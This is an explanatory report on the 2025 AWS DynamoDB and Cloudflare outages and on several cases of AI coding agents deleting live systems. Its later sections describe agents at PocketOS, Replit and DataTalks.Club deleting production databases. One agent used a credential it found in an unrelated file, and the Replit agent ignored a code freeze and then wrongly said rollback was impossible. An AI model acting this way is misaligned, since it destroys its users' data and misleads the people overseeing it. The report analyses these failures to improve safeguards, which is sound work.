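DynamoDB is a database that AWS runs for its customers and for many of its own services. Programs reach it by a name, which the domain name system (DNS) turns into the numeric address of a load balancer. The load balancer passes each request to one of many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region (a group of data centres that AWS runs as a unit). Machines fail and capacity grows all the time, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

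AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers for each DNS name and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors at separate sites in each region, all doing the same work, so that updates continue if one fails.

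Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the set in use, then switches one pointer, the record that customers look up, from the old set to the new one. An operator can undo the change by switching the pointer back. Old sets pile up, so after applying a plan, an Enactor also runs a clean-up that deletes sets much older than the one it just built.

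Each DNS name has a lock so that only one Enactor updates it at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this team needed one that would work even when DynamoDB was down, so it uses a text record in Route 53. If the lock is taken, the Enactor waits and tries again.

### How an old plan emptied the record

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. It then works through the DNS names one by one, which normally takes little time. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind. AWS's report mentioned only "unusually high delays", and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* asked why that Enactor had slowed down. Howard later explained that it had failed to get the lock several times in a row, when such failures are normally spread evenly across all three Enactors.

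Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing plans, and a second Enactor applied a much newer one to every name and started its clean-up. As the clean-up began, the delayed Enactor got the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and pointed the name at its old plan. Its initial check was out of date and did not prevent the change. The clean-up then deleted the old plan's records because they were many generations old, even though they had just come into use. From 23:48 Pacific time, lookups of the name returned a valid reply with no addresses.

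This was a race condition, meaning the result depended on the order in which two processes finished. Neither step would have done much harm alone. The team had allowed for an Enactor sometimes installing a slightly older plan, and the clean-up was safe as long as the plans it deleted were out of use. The clean-up selected plans by age, which until that night had been a good enough indication that they were out of use.

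If the Planner issues a plan every *p* minutes and the clean-up deletes plans more than *k* generations behind, an Enactor can hold a plan for about *k* × *p* minutes before it becomes eligible for deletion. With a plan every two minutes and a limit of 30 generations, that would be an hour. AWS has published neither figure, but issuing plans more often would shorten that time even if the Enactors were no slower.

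A check made at the start cannot protect a change made much later. AWS's lock already avoids this problem. Each batch of changes the Enactor sends to Route 53 begins by deleting and recreating the lock record. If the record has changed since the Enactor last read it, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch. A similar test on the live pointer should have made Route 53 reject the old plan, however late it came. AWS has not said whether its eventual fix works this way.

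### Why the automation could not repair its own fault

The Enactors kept running, and the next plan should have replaced the empty record almost at once, but a safety feature prevented this. Each time an Enactor switches the live pointer, the same batch sets a second pointer, the rollback record, to the plan that was in force until then. After the deletion there was no such plan. The code could not handle a rollback record that pointed at nothing, so the whole batch failed, as did the batch for every later plan.

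*AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage, including the redundant Enactors, the lock and the rollback record. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable.

Engineers identified the DNS fault at 00:38, fifty minutes after the outage began. The responsible team alone had received hundreds of alarms and needed fifteen minutes to sort through them, although one pointed directly to the cause. Many of the team's recovery tools required a working Enactor, so the engineers repaired some internal tools first, then restored the DNS records by 02:25. Customers' systems reconnected over the next fifteen minutes as stored copies of the empty reply expired.

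By 05:38 the team had switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every AWS region. It did not yet know exactly what had happened, but it knew that the same race condition could occur in any region. Switching them off was fairly safe, because DNS keeps serving the existing records when nothing updates them. The automation could no longer add capacity, but according to Kazuya's transcript, it never needs to do that in an emergency.

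### From one empty record to servers and load balancers

The record was empty for less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The rest of the disruption came from a misconfiguration cascade, in which one wrong setting causes other systems to fail or make wrong changes.

It began in EC2, the service that rents out servers. A management system holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. Servers that customers were already running worked normally throughout, but leases gradually expired, and EC2 does not start new servers on a machine without one. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the expired leases, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers made several other attempts before they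 began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 04:14 to empty its queues. Every machine had a lease again by 05:28.

New servers could now start, but some could not communicate. Network Manager, the system that sends each new server its network settings, had hours of delayed updates to work through and did not catch up until 10:36.

This backlog disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer, whose software uses health checks to choose which machines receive traffic. The software brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so checks on healthy machines alternately failed and passed. The software removed working capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after the next success. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 09:36 engineers turned off the failover,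 which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors.

An automatic repair caused some of the longest delays. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, automatically replaces a server whose credentials expire without renewal. This repair is sensible only if a new server is available, but the automation went ahead when EC2 could not supply one. Some Redshift clusters hung partway through the repair, and their owners could not query them. AWS restored the last of these at 04:05 on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

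AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass the system that holds account details if that system's responses failed, but the system returned invalid data instead, which caused the site to lock legitimate customers out of their support cases for almost three hours.

The separation between regions limited the damage. Each region has its own copy of the DNS automation, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those. But Redshift used a service in Northern Virginia to look up customers' user groups, so many Redshift customers in every region could not run queries for about an hour and a half.

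### A security fix at Cloudflare

At the start of December 2025, the industry learned of a critical vulnerability in the server components of React, a popular open-source framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall blocks requests to its customers' websites that look like attacks. To inspect a request, it holds the body in memory, at the time up to 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts up to 1 megabyte by default, so an attacker could have used a request too large for the firewall to inspect fully. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers began raising the firewall's limit to 1 megabyte.

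They did this through a system that applies changes gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger limit. Nobody needed the tool at that point, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through a different system, which sends settings to every server in the network within seconds and cannot apply them gradually.

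The engineers turned off the tool with a killswitch, which quickly disables a misbehaving firewall rule. They had used it several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, so the other set did not run. The code that processes the results then tried to read the missing output and failed with an error. This bug had been in the code for many years.

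The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and had reached the whole network by 08:48. It caused almost every request to return an error on websites that ran on Cloudflare's older proxy software and used its managed firewall rules. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

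Undoing the change therefore took one minute, but the engineers took more than twenty minutes to start. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan the company published two weeks later, attributes part of the delay to Cloudflare's own security systems, which kept staff from reaching the tools they needed.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that leaving customers exposed was also a risk, and treats the outage as an example of the trade-off between security and reliability. That description fits the larger memory limit, but the engineers were rolling that change out gradually. A separate housekeeping change broke the websites, and nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that it had to reach every server at once.

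Cloudflare also knew the danger of releasing a change everywhere at once. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a longer outage that began with a change to a database's permissions, after which a faulty file for detecting bots reached the whole network immediately. Cloudflare began reviewing its global configuration system and working on gradual releases, but seventeen days later the work was unfinished and engineers were still using the old system.

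### Old information and missing stages

AWS's delayed Enactor acted on information that had been correct when it checked but was out of date by the time it acted. Cloudflare's engineers had current information about the rule they were turning off, but they used the killswitch in an untried way on every server at once. Checking that the information was still current, which AWS's system failed to do, would not have helped Cloudflare, because its settings had not changed unexpectedly.

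Cloudflare lacked a staged rollout, in which an operator applies a change to a small part of a system first and continues only if that part stays healthy. A staged rollout probably would not have prevented AWS's outage, because it tests only the change itself. The old plan would probably have passed, since its records worked until the clean-up, a separate process, deleted them moments later.

A staged rollout would have made the Cloudflare outage much smaller. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, with affected customers spread evenly among them, about 0.28% of Cloudflare's traffic would have failed instead of 28%. If an automatic rollback had followed the first alerts, the failure might have lasted four minutes instead of 25. Together, the two measures would have cut the number of failed requests by a factor of about 600.

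This arithmetic applies only to faults that quickly affect something the operator measures. Closing the firewall rule that the warehouse contractor relies on might well pass a staged rollout, because idle connections can survive for days. Staging also takes time, so companies that respond to attacks like to have a faster way to deploy changes. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment, though often useful, is "rarely necessary".

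Any tool that reads a setting and changes it later may act on outdated information. AWS Config's automatic repairs can start from an old snapshot, and a setting can change during the ten minutes an AI agent spends investigating before it acts. The safest approach is to make the change conditional, so that it fails if the setting is no longer what the tool read.

### What the companies changed

AWS had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October. It applied the fix to one region on 24 October and had the automation running again in all regions by 28 October.

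The fix was hard to validate because an ordinary test might run a million times without reproducing the timing. The team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets software examine every possible sequence of steps. The model showed that the original design was sound and that small changes over the years had introduced the race. A model from the design stage would therefore not have revealed the race unless someone had updated it as the code changed.

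The team used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to help write the model and compare it with the production code. Amazon Q found the critical differences, along with some that were deliberate simplifications in the model. Its log analysis also needed checking. It identified a first failure at 23:49:33, but the outage had begun at 23:48, so that failure was an effect of the fault rather than its cause. The analysis still narrowed the search and helped the engineers reconstruct the sequence of events.

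AWS also promised changes to the systems that failed later in the cascade. It said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. Such a limit reduces the damage from faulty health checks without having to detect that they are faulty. For EC2, AWS promised to test the lease recovery process and to slow incoming work as queues grow.

Howard said the team planned, in the longer term, to divide DynamoDB into cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS automation, so that a bad update affects only the customers in one cell. The team was also considering a slow lane for routine DNS changes and a fast lane for emergencies. Most DNS plans came from capacity and traffic adjustments that could have waited, and Howard said that with fewer plans the race would never have shown up. However, engineers would rarely use the fast lane, so they could not be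 sure it would work when they needed it. This worry is reasonable, since Cloudflare's killswitch failed the first time anyone used it on that kind of rule.

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion report, published in spring 2026, most internal configuration changes now go through a system called Snapstone, which releases them gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses them automatically if something breaks. Where possible, software that receives settings it cannot read keeps using the last good ones. Cloudflare also set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill in April 2026.

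AI reviewers now check Cloudflare's code against rules drawn from past incidents. Cloudflare says its work would have prevented both of its outages. For the December outage, the gradual releases support that claim better than the AI review does, because the faulty code was years old and a reviewer that looked only at new code might never have reached it.

The safety programme also contributed to an outage. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own IP addresses, which made some of their services unreachable (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the faulty change was part of Code Orange. It was meant to automate the routine removal of customers' addresses, which staff had been doing by hand.

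### What a person's approval would have prevented

Nobody at AWS approved individual DNS updates, and it is hard to see how anyone could have, with so many records changing so often. Even if an engineer had been required to approve each plan, they would have had no reason to refuse the delayed Enactor's plan, which was newer than the one in force when that Enactor started. The approval would then have gone out of date, as the Enactor's check did, and waiting for it would have lengthened the delay. An expiring approval, as in the Kubernetes gateway design described earlier, would help only if it expired before the plan was old enough for the clean-up to delete.

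Requiring approval for the clean-up would have stopped the deletion only if the request showed that the plan was in use at that moment. A program with the same information could have refused the deletion without asking anyone.

At Cloudflare, people had already made the decision. The company does not say whether a second engineer reviewed it, but a reviewer would have seen a request to turn off an internal tool by an established procedure, with no expected effect on customers, and most reviewers would probably have approved it. A reviewer who knew the code very well might have asked whether anyone had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule before. A more likely objection was that the global configuration system had helped cause a major outage less than three weeks earlier. But a rule against sending non-urgent changes through that system would have stopped this one more reliably than an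 approver, who might have been tired or in a hurry.

An approver is more useful when someone with the right knowledge would recognise that a request is wrong, as with a request to delete the contractor's firewall rule. In these two outages, people helped more after the change than they would have before it. Engineers restored DynamoDB's records by hand, switched off the failover that was removing healthy machines, and reverted Cloudflare's change. These repairs took longer because AWS's recovery tools depended on the Enactor and Cloudflare's security systems locked staff out.

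## The Kiro incident at Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. AWS engineers had been using Kiro, a coding agent that the company launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. Kiro is separate from AWS DevOps Agent, which handles incidents for customers. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether Kiro caused the interruption. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders have only press reports and Amazon's statements.

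### The two accounts

The Financial Times published its account on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them that engineer's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

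Employees also told the newspaper about an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, AWS's older coding assistant. A senior AWS employee said that in both cases engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that a misconfigured role had caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and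 that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that some Amazon employees doubted the tools' usefulness while the company was pressing 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

### What is agreed and what remains open

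Both accounts describe a December interruption of Cost Explorer that involved an AI tool and an engineer with too many permissions, and was followed by new safeguards. An Amazon spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters.

The claims that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro deleted the environment come from the anonymous sources. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied there that Kiro deleted a production environment. Amazon forcefully disputed other parts of the story, so its silence on these points makes them somewhat more credible.

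The extent of the interruption is also unclear. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Cost Explorer went down across AWS's entire China partition, the separate version of AWS that serves the mainland. AWS told The Decoder that the interruption affected one of the two regions there. Both accounts could be right if one region ran Cost Explorer for the whole partition. Quinn adds that Kiro tore down and replaced resources through CloudFormation, which would fit "delete and recreate", but names no source for this.

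The dispute over the second event is mostly about where it happened. According to GeekWire, the original Financial Times story already included Amazon's admission of a second incident, which Amazon said did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. After Amazon published its denial, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore accepts that there was a second incident but denies that there was a second AWS outage. So little is public about the incident that it adds almost nothing to the evidence on agents.

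### How Kiro could make the change

Two separate controls stood between Kiro and the live environment: Kiro's own approval prompts and the permissions of the role it used.

Kiro's *Privacy & Security* documentation page from July 2025 describes how the approval prompts worked five months before the incident. In the default mode, called Autopilot, the agent could create, change and delete files in a project without asking. It needed approval for every command outside a short list of harmless ones, such as listing a folder or searching a file. Users could let other commands run without approval by adding them to a trusted list. Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation "before taking any action" was therefore true of a command that deletes cloud resources but not of file edits.

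With those defaults, somebody must have approved the deletion or switched off the prompt for it beforehand. Alternatively, Amazon may have run Kiro internally with different settings. It has not said which happened. The senior employee's description suggests that nobody was checking individual commands.

The prompts are part of Kiro, and AWS does not check whether anyone has answered them. The same documentation warns that Kiro may have access to AWS credentials stored on the user's machine. A call made with those credentials carries the engineer's identity and succeeds if the engineer's role allows it. The prompts are therefore the looser kind of approval gate described earlier, enforced only by the tool's own code. Once the engineer turns them off, the role is the only limit left, and this engineer's role allowed more than AWS had intended.

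### How an agent gets past a two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve a critical action. AWS's *Best practice 5.2* recommends one even when a company has already minimized permissions, because someone must still be able to take dangerous actions such as deleting data.

AWS's *Apply the principle of separation of duties to shell access* describes one way to enforce such a rule. An engineer who wants to run commands on a server files a request, and a colleague reviews and approves it before the session opens. The engineer then decides which commands to run. This is reasonable if the engineer understands the system and will hesitate before deleting something customers use.

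Suppose a colleague approves an engineer's plan to fix a billing fault, and the engineer then hands the session to an agent. The colleague trusted the engineer's judgement, but the agent now chooses the commands. If one of them is a deletion, the engineer may catch it by reading each command before it runs, but nobody reviews it if the confirmation prompts are off. The company's two-person approval rule still appears to have worked because the request has two names on it.

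The rule seems to have failed earlier than that at AWS, since the Financial Times's sources said no second approval was necessary. The most likely explanation is that AWS relied on engineers not having permission to change production alone. An overly broad role would have removed that obstacle for both the engineer and Kiro. This would fit both accounts, but Amazon has not published enough detail to confirm it.

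Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. On that view, the access was wrong whether a person or an AI agent used it, which supports Amazon's explanation.

### Was it user error?

Amazon is right that the role mattered. Kiro could not have carried out the deletion if the role had not allowed it, and an engineer with the same role could have run the same command.

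But a role only determines which actions are possible, and its user chooses among them. The chance of an outage like this one is the chance that the role allows the deletion, times the chance that the user then chooses it, times the chance that nobody stops it. Amazon's argument is about the role. It also said that a manual action could have had the same result, which shows that people can make this choice too, but not that they make it as often as agents do. If an engineer deleted a live environment in one repair out of 10,000 and an agent did so in one out of 500, the same faulty role would lead to twenty times as many deletions per repair when the agent used it.

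Those rates are invented, and neither side has published real ones. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and one incident is not enough to tell whether they are.

Teams that use infrastructure as code often delete and rebuild a test environment because that is quicker than finding the fault. In a live environment, the same repair leaves customers without the service until the rebuild finishes. An experienced engineer would normally know which kind of environment they were working on, while an agent can go only on its instructions, the files and the output of its commands. Neither account includes what the engineer asked Kiro to do, which matters a great deal. If the instruction was to rebuild the environment, "user error" is a fair description, but if it was to fix a small fault, Kiro's choice was a large part of the cause.

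AWS's guidance treats an agent's judgement as a separate risk. In April 2026, AWS advised customers that developers often have broad permissions because human judgement serves as a safeguard, and that an agent using a developer's credentials acts without that judgement. One of its examples is an agent that wrongly concludes that production data is unused and deletes it to save money. Kiro's *Security considerations*, updated in June 2026, warns that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" might terminate running servers. It also tells users not to switch off the prompts in production and makes them responsible for everything Kiro does. Neither document mentions the Cost Explorer incident, but both describe the kind of mistake that Amazon's public statement left out.

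If the Financial Times's sources are right, the interruption would not have happened without a role with overly broad permissions, Kiro's choice to delete the environment, and an engineer who let the deletion proceed. "User error" covers the role and the lack of supervision but does not explain Kiro's choice.

### What Amazon changed

After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff additional training. The Decoder argues that adding these measures only afterwards casts doubt on the claim of user error. That argument is weak, because companies also add safeguards after human mistakes. The choice of safeguard is more informative, because AWS could have fixed a misconfigured role by correcting it, whereas peer review adds a second person's judgement.

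Peer review helps more if the colleague sees the exact change, because they can then ask whether customers are using the environment. If the colleague only approves an engineer's access and an agent then works under it, they may never see the deletion. Amazon describes its review as covering "production access" and has not said which kind it introduced.

Reviews also take people's time, and Quinn objects that Amazon was laying off thousands of the people who would have to do them. Developers elsewhere often skip such checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In it, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

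Permissions can limit what an agent does without relying on anyone's attention. In March 2026, AWS described a way to let agents read stored files but not delete them, while their users can still delete them by hand. It works when the agent reaches AWS through an AWS-managed server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS marks each request from such a server, and a policy can deny any marked request to delete a file.

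In its April guidance, AWS acknowledges a large gap in this method. Coding agents such as Kiro can also run ordinary AWS commands in a shell. Those requests do not pass through the server, so they are not marked and the policy does not stop them. For these commands, AWS recommends giving the agent a separate role with fewer permissions than its user. Such a role would have protected Cost Explorer if it had excluded deletion and Kiro had lacked access to the engineer's own credentials.

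Kiro's controls have also changed since the incident. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, updated in November 2026, users can write rules that block an action even if another rule allows it. In an optional mode called "Approve for me", an AI model approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user. The documentation tells users to keep their blocking rules when they turn this mode on. The mode reduces prompts, but some commands run without a person seeing them first.

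### Outages in Amazon's retail business in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had a series of outages. Press coverage soon connected them with the Kiro incident, but Amazon says they were limited to its retail infrastructure and did not involve AWS.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. On 10 March, the retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had written to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

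A briefing document for the meeting originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw the document and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion does not show whether the reference was accurate. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

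The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme for 335 critical retail systems under which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's denial is compatible with NDTV's report if the reviews apply to every change, whether or not an engineer used AI.

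In the only incident Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, the tool made no changes, so withholding its write access would not have prevented the mistake. Amazon also said its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. A staged rollout or narrower permissions could have limited the damage, whatever the source of the error.

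## Deleted databases: PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit

Amazon has kept most details of the Cost Explorer interruption private. In three other cases, between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted live databases and the owners published accounts of what happened. All three recovered their data, but two waited a day or more without knowing whether it still existed.

### One call at PocketOS

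PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume, a virtual disk, rented from the cloud platform Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the database's deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked, deleted a volume to fix it.

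The agent needed an API token, which authenticates a program much as an AWS access key does. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove website domains and did not realise it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway a one-line deletion request with the token and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

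Nobody had given the agent permission to delete production data, but it could do so because an agent that can run commands can use any credential it can read.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. This was close to true of PocketOS's token, which had account scope and so, according to Railway's *Public API*, could do anything its owner could do in any workspace. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers can also create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but accepts that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. Website domains usually belong to production, so a token limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token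 limited to one kind of action, and of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps offers such detailed permissions.

Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a deletion made in the web dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. Eleven days earlier, another customer had made the same API call while repairing a database that would not start, and had deleted the wrong volume. That customer's forum post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

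### When it happened and how much came back

Crane posted on Saturday 25 April 2026 that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, which was 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April, by which time the story had spread.

The OECD entry also reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30-hour figure comes from Crane's post, which was written 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers could work again, but every booking from the past three months was missing. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

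The missing data came back on Sunday, according to Leib's ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post in which Crane announced the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". By both parties' accounts, PocketOS suffered no lasting loss, but it was without its recent records for about two days.

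Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and neither has explained the long gap that followed. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The reply to the earlier customer suggests that some Railway staff nevertheless treated an API deletion as final.

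### What Railway changed

Railway changed the API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, a volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as it does when deleted through the dashboard. Railway also delays the deletion of the volume's backups and has promised to review how customers create tokens.

Abdelwahab advises customers to connect agents through Railway's own Model Context Protocol server. The server offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens, and leaves no token on the developer's disk for an agent to find. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there goes too far.

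Some of the weaknesses remained in August 2026. Railway's database guide warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommended separate exports. Railway had introduced access groups, which limit the projects each team member can see, but according to its documentation they do not change what a workspace token can reach.

### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed its AWS infrastructure with Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed in that file, so its effect depends on which state file is in the working folder.

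Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), begins on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to an existing Terraform project. Claude had recommended a separate project, but sharing one would save $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the production systems as if they didn't exist and started recreating them. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

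While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied the Terraform archive from the old laptop. Claude unpacked it, and the production state file replaced the temporary one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then proposed finishing the clean-up with "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the duplicates. The command would have removed only duplicates if the temporary file had still been in place. Instead, it deleted the whole course platform, including the network, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

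The missing file on the new laptop caused only the duplicates, although Fortune traces the deletion to that setup mistake. Terraform could not destroy production until it had the correct file again. The failure resembles AWS's DNS outage, in which an action was safe when first checked but dangerous by the time it ran.

Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had also turned off Claude's permission prompts. He saw the proposal, thought it made sense and let it go ahead. He therefore approved the idea of a clean-up without reading the list of deletions, which would have included the database.

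Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but the automatic snapshots had been deleted with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that was hidden from customers. He could not have included it in a recovery plan, because he could neither see it nor restore it himself. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and the table of students' answers again had 1,943,200 rows.

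### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software business leaders, was building an app by describing it to the coding agent on the online platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on code changes. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

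This agent could write to the live database as part of ordinary development, without a stray token, because the app used the same database for testing and for live data. Lemkin had not realised this. Replit also had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, according to his post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit's ordinary recovery feature could restore.

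Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and production, and a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a real code freeze. The Stack reports that Masad also pointed to backups that restore a project's entire state in one click. Replit's current tools recover development and production separately. According to Replit's documentation, a development rollback returns the files, the test database and the agent's memory to an earlier point but never changes production. Replit's *Data recovery* lists a separate history for the production database, which goes back seven days on the Core plan.

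The four parts of each case compare as follows:

| Case | Decision | Permission | Missing check | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent chose to delete a volume | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | A confirmation or delay for API deletions | Backups held by Railway, after about two days |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent proposed the command and Grigorev let it run | Grigorev's access to AWS | A review of the resources on the deletion list | A snapshot only AWS could see, after 24 hours |
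| Replit | The agent ran the commands despite the freeze | Write access to a database shared with production | A freeze that the platform could enforce | Replit's rollback feature |

### Why a prompt is not an access control

All three owners had given their agents instructions that should have prevented the deletions. PocketOS's project rules covered destructive commands, Lemkin had declared the freeze, and Grigorev had told Claude not to touch production.

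Training makes a language model likely to follow the instructions in its prompt, but does not guarantee that it always will. The server that receives the agent's request does not receive the prompt. Railway's server checked the token, which allowed the deletion, and would have accepted the request whatever the prompt prohibited. An access control makes the server refuse the request regardless of the agent's instructions. Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

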